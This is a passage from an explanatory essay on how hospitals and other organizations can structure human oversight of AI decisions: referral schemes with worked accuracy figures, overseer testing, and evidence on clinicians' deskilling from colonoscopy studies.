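| The machine ranks, a person chooses | Job interviews | The final choice is complex | The field |
| The machine acts, a person can reverse it | Blocking a credit card | Delay does harm and reversal is easy | Whether the result is plainly wrong |
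| The machine prevails | A truck pulls over because its driver is asleep | The person may be impaired | Nothing, since they cannot override |
| Either can trigger action | Biopsy of a mole | Misses cost far more than false alarms | The warning signs |
| Each checks the other | Mammograms | Both kinds of mistake are costly | The field |

Some disagreements have no right answer for an expert to find. If an algorithm that allocates kidneys scores one patient 9.542 and another 9.541, the firm considers the two effectively equal. A transplant surgeon could study both files and find no medical reason to prefer either patient. The hospital needs a fair way to break ties, which a better-qualified overseer would not provide.

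### Dividing the work

Gaube and colleagues propose spreading oversight over several people in at least three layers. In the real-time layer, someone such as a radiologist corrects single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, developers or safety staff watch the AI's results over weeks and redesign or retrain it. In the compliance layer, officers enforce laws and contracts. One person can work in more than one layer, as when a radiologist overrides a finding and also reports that the software keeps making the same mistake.

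The layers need different kinds of expertise. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) discusses a hospital algorithm that used patients' past costs to measure how much care they needed. Black patients had cost less at the same level of need, so the algorithm recommended less help for them. A doctor who checked one patient's file might have seen nothing odd about the recommendation. The pattern appears across many patients, so finding it is a job for someone who knows statistics and understands what the algorithm measures.

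Dividing the work can also leave gaps. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system, they found that each of two designated overseers might leave a problem to the other. Organizations using their template write down every overseer's skills, authority and duties, which would expose such gaps. The template sets no minimum for those skills, so a rule-maker would have to add one.

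Real-time overseers can be experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that had graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for mistakes the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The researchers did not measure how many errors each approach caught, but the workshops suggest that subject experts also need to know where the system tends to fail.

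### Experts only on appeal

Cohen and colleagues would let the AI decide first and bring in a human expert only if someone affected by the decision objects. This saves experts' time, and the person who objects may have information that the AI lacked. An algorithm that ranks patients for kidneys might sensibly factor in their distance from the donor, but a human reviewer could make an exception for a patient in Hawaii, where every organ has to travel unusually far.

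They also propose varying how freely the expert may override the AI. The expert would correct only clear errors on questions of pure accuracy, such as whether a spot on an x-ray needs a closer look, because the AI may judge these better. The expert would decide questions of fairness from scratch. A reviewer's power would then depend on what the reviewer is likely to know better than the AI. The older professions seldom set a reviewer's power this way.

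The weakness is that someone has to appeal. A patient whom an algorithm has moved down a transplant list has reason to object, but a patient given a wrong but plausible diagnosis does not, and one who gets an unnecessary treatment may be grateful for it. Cohen and colleagues worry that only sophisticated or wealthy people will appeal, and suggest free assistants modeled on public defenders, or payments for successful appeals. Those measures would help only people who suspect a mistake.

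### A generalist who refers, a specialist who decides

A hospital could instead have a less specialized doctor review every case and choose which ones the expert sees. In a hypothetical example, an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no judgments about whether patients need a certain treatment, and 50 are wrong. A generalist catches 70 percent of the wrong judgments and doubts 10 percent of the right ones. A specialist catches 90 percent of the wrong ones and doubts 5 percent of the right ones.

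A generalist who may replace the AI's judgments fixes 35 and spoils 95. A specialist who reviews everything fixes 45 and spoils about 48. Neither breaks even, so the hospital would get slightly better results from the AI alone than from the specialist, and much better than from the generalist.

Now suppose the generalist may only refer cases to the specialist. They refer the 35 wrong judgments they noticed and the 95 right ones they mistakenly doubted, 130 in all. The specialist reverses 90 percent of the 35, or about 32, and 5 percent of the 95, or about 5. The AI's other 870 judgments stand.

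| Arrangement | Cases the specialist sees | Fixed | Spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Generalist replaces | 0 | 35 | 95 | 89.0% |
| Specialist reviews everything | 1,000 | 45 | 48 | 94.8% |
| Generalist refers, specialist decides | 130 | 32 | 5 | 97.7% |
| The same, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible | 130 | 35 | 48 | 93.8% |

The two doctors together do better than either alone because the generalist refers cases in which the AI is more likely to be wrong. The AI is right in 95 percent of all cases but in only 73 percent of the referred ones, so the specialist has far fewer right answers to overturn by mistake for each wrong one they can fix.

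Appeals would probably reach fewer of the mistakes. Patients contest 18 percent of Medicare Advantage's refusals of nursing-facility care. If they contested this AI's wrong judgments at the same rate, the specialist would see 9 of the 50 mistakes and fix about 8.

### When both doctors make the same mistake

The 97.7 percent figure assumes that the two doctors' errors are independent, meaning the specialist is no more likely to be wrong about a correct judgment that the generalist doubts than about any other correct judgment. Real mistakes tend to cluster, because the same odd scan or misleading history can fool both doctors.

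The last row of the table shows the extreme case. A specialist who saw all 950 right judgments would wrongly reverse about 48. If all 48 are among the 95 right judgments the generalist refers, the specialist wrongly reverses 48 instead of 5. Even if the specialist also fixes all 35 referred mistakes, accuracy falls below that of the AI alone.

Referral can still help when there is a good deal of overlap. If the specialist still fixes about 32 judgments, referral helps until they wrongly reverse a third of the right judgments they see, which is more than six times their usual rate. A hospital could test for overlap by mixing some unlabeled, unreferred cases into the specialist's work and comparing the specialist's error rates on referred and unreferred cases.

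Showing both doctors the AI's answer first may mislead them in the same way. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on a legal task. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who gave their own judgment before seeing it came closer to what the testimony supported than people who saw the advice first. When the advice was right, seeing it first seemed to help in one experiment, but the advantage was not statistically significant in the second, larger one.

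The specialist could therefore record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer or the generalist's reasons. Debevoise & Plimpton describe a version of this for mammograms. The machine sends scans to a radiologist without revealing whether its result was uncertain or a high-confidence finding of cancer. If the radiologist calls a scan normal after a high-confidence finding of cancer, a warning prompts a second look. The radiologist can still overrule the machine, but has to consider the disagreement first. This takes more of the radiologist's time, so it is more practical for a hospital to do with 130 cases than with 1,000.

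### Should unmatched people be able to stop an AI?

The generalist in the example doubts the same 130 judgments whether allowed to replace them or only to refer them, so the difference in accuracy, almost 9 percentage points, comes entirely from how those judgments are then handled. This is a strong argument for letting people without matching expertise stop an AI's judgment but not substitute their own. Such a rule is also practical, because a hospital usually has a generalist on duty at night but may not have a specialist.

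Of the generalist's 130 stops, 95 are unnecessary. Compared with using the AI alone, the hospital gets about 27 more judgments right but delays 130, or roughly five delays for each extra right judgment. This is worthwhile if a wrong judgment does more than about five times as much harm as a delay. That is probably true for a knee operation that can wait, but may not be true in an emergency department.

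People may also stop too much when stopping has no downside for them. Suppose a nervous generalist refers 80 percent of the wrong judgments and 30 percent of the right ones. The specialist now reviews 325 cases instead of 130, fixing 36 and spoiling about 14. The generalist has caught more mistakes, but the hospital gains only about 22 right judgments instead of 27. A rule that permits stops should therefore require the hospital to track how many were needless. But if the rule also punishes people for each needless stop, they will let doubtful judgments through.

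For a baby like K, the harm from a stop depends on what the AI recommended. If it recommended nitric oxide, the baby goes without the gas until a neonatologist answers. If it recommended against the gas, a stop doesn't change the baby's treatment. The rule should require the hospital to specify what happens to the patient until a specialist answers, and specialists should decide this in advance for each kind of judgment.

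In some cases the AI's judgment should take effect while the specialist reviews it. Debevoise & Plimpton recommend this for suspected credit card fraud, where the machine blocks the card at once and a person can unblock it later. Their conditions include that even a short delay would pose a serious risk and that the decision is easy to reverse. Starting a drug may meet both conditions, but removing an organ does not meet the second.

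A stop also needs a deadline. A generalist who can delay a treatment until it is too late to help has in effect replaced the AI's judgment. When the deadline passes, the rule could let the AI's judgment take effect or give the patient standard care. If no specialist can ever answer in time, the hospital must again rely on the generalist alone, whose overrides did harm in the example. It should then let the generalist stop only those judgments they are nearly certain are wrong.

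A rule could stop overseers without matching expertise from replacing an AI's judgment but let them freely send it back to be redone. The strongest objection to this limit is that some mistakes are obvious to anyone. A nurse who sees that the AI has used another patient's weight should not have to wait for a specialist to approve the correction. Under this rule, the nurse could enter the right weight and run the system again without approval, because that sends the judgment back and requires knowing only the patient's weight.

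### Certificates or test results?

*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, proposes that rules require overseers to demonstrate that they can override a system when necessary, rather than merely be present. An organization could test this by giving candidates past cases that include both right and wrong AI answers, then measuring how often they catch the wrong answers and how often they override the right ones.

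The test has to be fairly large. With 200 right answers, a person whose actual false-override rate is 5 percent would usually score between 2 and 8 percent, and a person whose actual rate is 10 percent would usually score between 6 and 14 percent, so the test would distinguish most such people. With only 20 right answers, the first person would make one mistake on average and the second would make two, so luck could easily reverse their ranking.

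A specialty certificate is most useful where an organization has too few cases for a test, as with rare diseases. For common judgments, a rule could accept a certificate as grounds to start overseeing, but require measured results before someone may override the AI without a colleague's agreement. A general pediatrician with excellent results on newborns could then qualify, while a neonatologist with poor results could not. Overseers would need a new test after each major update to the AI, because the new version may make different mistakes.

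A performance test is hard to score because someone must decide which past answers were right, and for many treatments the outcome doesn't show which answer was right. People may also concentrate harder in a test than in routine work, so a hospital could mix some test cases into that work, provided it removes them before they reach a patient's record.

### Rare fields, and who checks the overseers

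For fields with few experts, Cohen and colleagues suggest sending cases from many places to one specialized team. They compare this to the single American court that hears patent appeals, and to tumor boards, where doctors from several specialties decide together how to treat a complex cancer. If many hospitals use the same AI, an independent body could review cases for all of them.

If a hospital's AI made 100 judgments a year in a rare field, the generalist in the example would refer about 13. No hospital would employ a specialist for that, but fifty such hospitals sharing a central team would refer about 650 cases to it. The team would also see enough of the AI's mistakes to recognize patterns. However, the team may not know how a particular hospital has adapted the software, and Cohen and colleagues note that privacy law or fear of liability could prevent hospitals from sharing records.

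The rule must also cover cases where no suitable overseer exists. A hospital could stop using the AI for those judgments, just as an audit firm cannot issue its report without a qualified reviewer. It could also let the AI act alone if tests on past cases show that it does better than the available doctors. Letting the AI act alone is uncomfortable, but more honest than naming an overseer who makes the results worse.

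Overseers need checking too. Gaube and colleagues give a radiology example in which a senior radiologist audits decisions while clinical safety officers watch for changes in the AI's performance. A committee can restrict the AI to certain patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it.

Random audits will find few of the mistakes that a generalist lets through. In the worked example, the generalist accepted 870 judgments, of which 15, or fewer than 2 percent, are wrong. An auditor who rechecked 100 of them at random would expect to find one or two mistakes, too few to distinguish a careful generalist from a careless one. Measuring the catch rate with the hidden test cases would take less work, because the hospital can decide how many wrong answers to include. Random audits are still worth doing because they can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to put in the test.

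### Will there be enough experts?

All these arrangements need specialists who keep their skills. Using AI may undermine the expertise people need to oversee it, which Gaube and colleagues call a central dilemma. Most of the medical evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

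Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI tool that was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The drop remained significant when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

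Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the tool and become less focused without it. But on days when the AI was on, the doctors also found adenomas less often than before, in 25.3 percent of patients, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the rate on AI days should have stayed at or above the old level. Other things may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of procedures nearly doubled. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation and treats the result as an early signal.

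Two other studies found no such decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese hospital for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas stayed good in the rooms without AI, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. But doctors can improve through ordinary experience in three years, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

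*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 doctors in Norway before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
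|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the result is consistent with a modest decline, but probably not one as large as in Poland. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase, so the result for that group is less certain.

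The Norwegian study isn't an exact replication, because its doctors had stopped using AI altogether when the researchers tested them for lost skill, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may therefore be temporary. That would reassure a hospital whose AI breaks down for a month, but overseers work with AI all the time, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors. None of the three studies measured whether the doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, which matters most for oversight.

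*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which overseers of AI-written code have to do. These engineers had failed to learn something new, though, and experts may lose skills they already have in a different way. Lenharo also describes accountants who, after using an automated system for more than a decade, could no longer do several routine tasks without it.

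People may not need some of the skills they lose. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when complications arose. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without open surgery. The comparison is fair for tasks that AI takes over completely. But keyhole surgeons learned to deal with the complications of keyhole surgery, whereas a doctor who cannot diagnose unaided has no obvious way to notice a wrong diagnosis. Chehade's optimism would apply to oversight if better tools could find the AI's mistakes for the overseer.

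### Practice without AI

The World Economic Forum article compares overseers to pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot, and argues that employers should schedule similar practice instead of leaving it to individuals. The Decoder reports that experts who commented on the Polish study also called for regular practice without AI, along with training and monitoring of doctors' performance. Nobody yet knows how much practice is enough. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that deskilling has no established solution.

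Doctors who practice without AI on real patients may miss growths they would have found with it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which doctors of every skill level detected more adenomas with AI. In Norway, inexperienced doctors found polyps in about 8 more patients per 100 when they used it. If they had practiced on 100 patients without AI, about 8 might have gone home with a polyp that AI would have helped the doctor find. Experienced Norwegian doctors did not benefit from the tool, so practicing without it would have done their patients little harm.

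With scans, a hospital can avoid most of this drawback. The radiologist reads the scan alone and records an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, so the radiologist gets practice and the patient still benefits from the AI. This takes longer than reading with the AI from the start, and a busy department may be tempted to drop it. The same approach is harder to arrange for colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to examine the bowel a second time. Recorded procedures could provide some practice, although watching a video doesn't teach a doctor to steer the camera.

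AI can also help train new overseers. *The future of hepatology* describes Gravity Spy, a project in which volunteers classify noise in data from gravitational-wave detectors. The software gives beginners the cases it classifies with high confidence and sends ambiguous ones to experienced volunteers. Volunteers who learned this way reached 95 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for a control group, and they corrected some of the software's errors. However, classifying noise is much simpler than practicing medicine, and the volunteers' mistakes could not harm patients.

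A hospital that uses referrals could train its generalists in a similar way by telling them what the specialist decided in each case and why. A general pediatrician who read the specialists' replies after referring a hundred newborns would learn a good deal about which doubts were justified. The specialists would also need to see some ordinary cases. If they saw only the referred ones, in which the AI is wrong more than a quarter of the time, they might come to expect mistakes and start reversing correct judgments.
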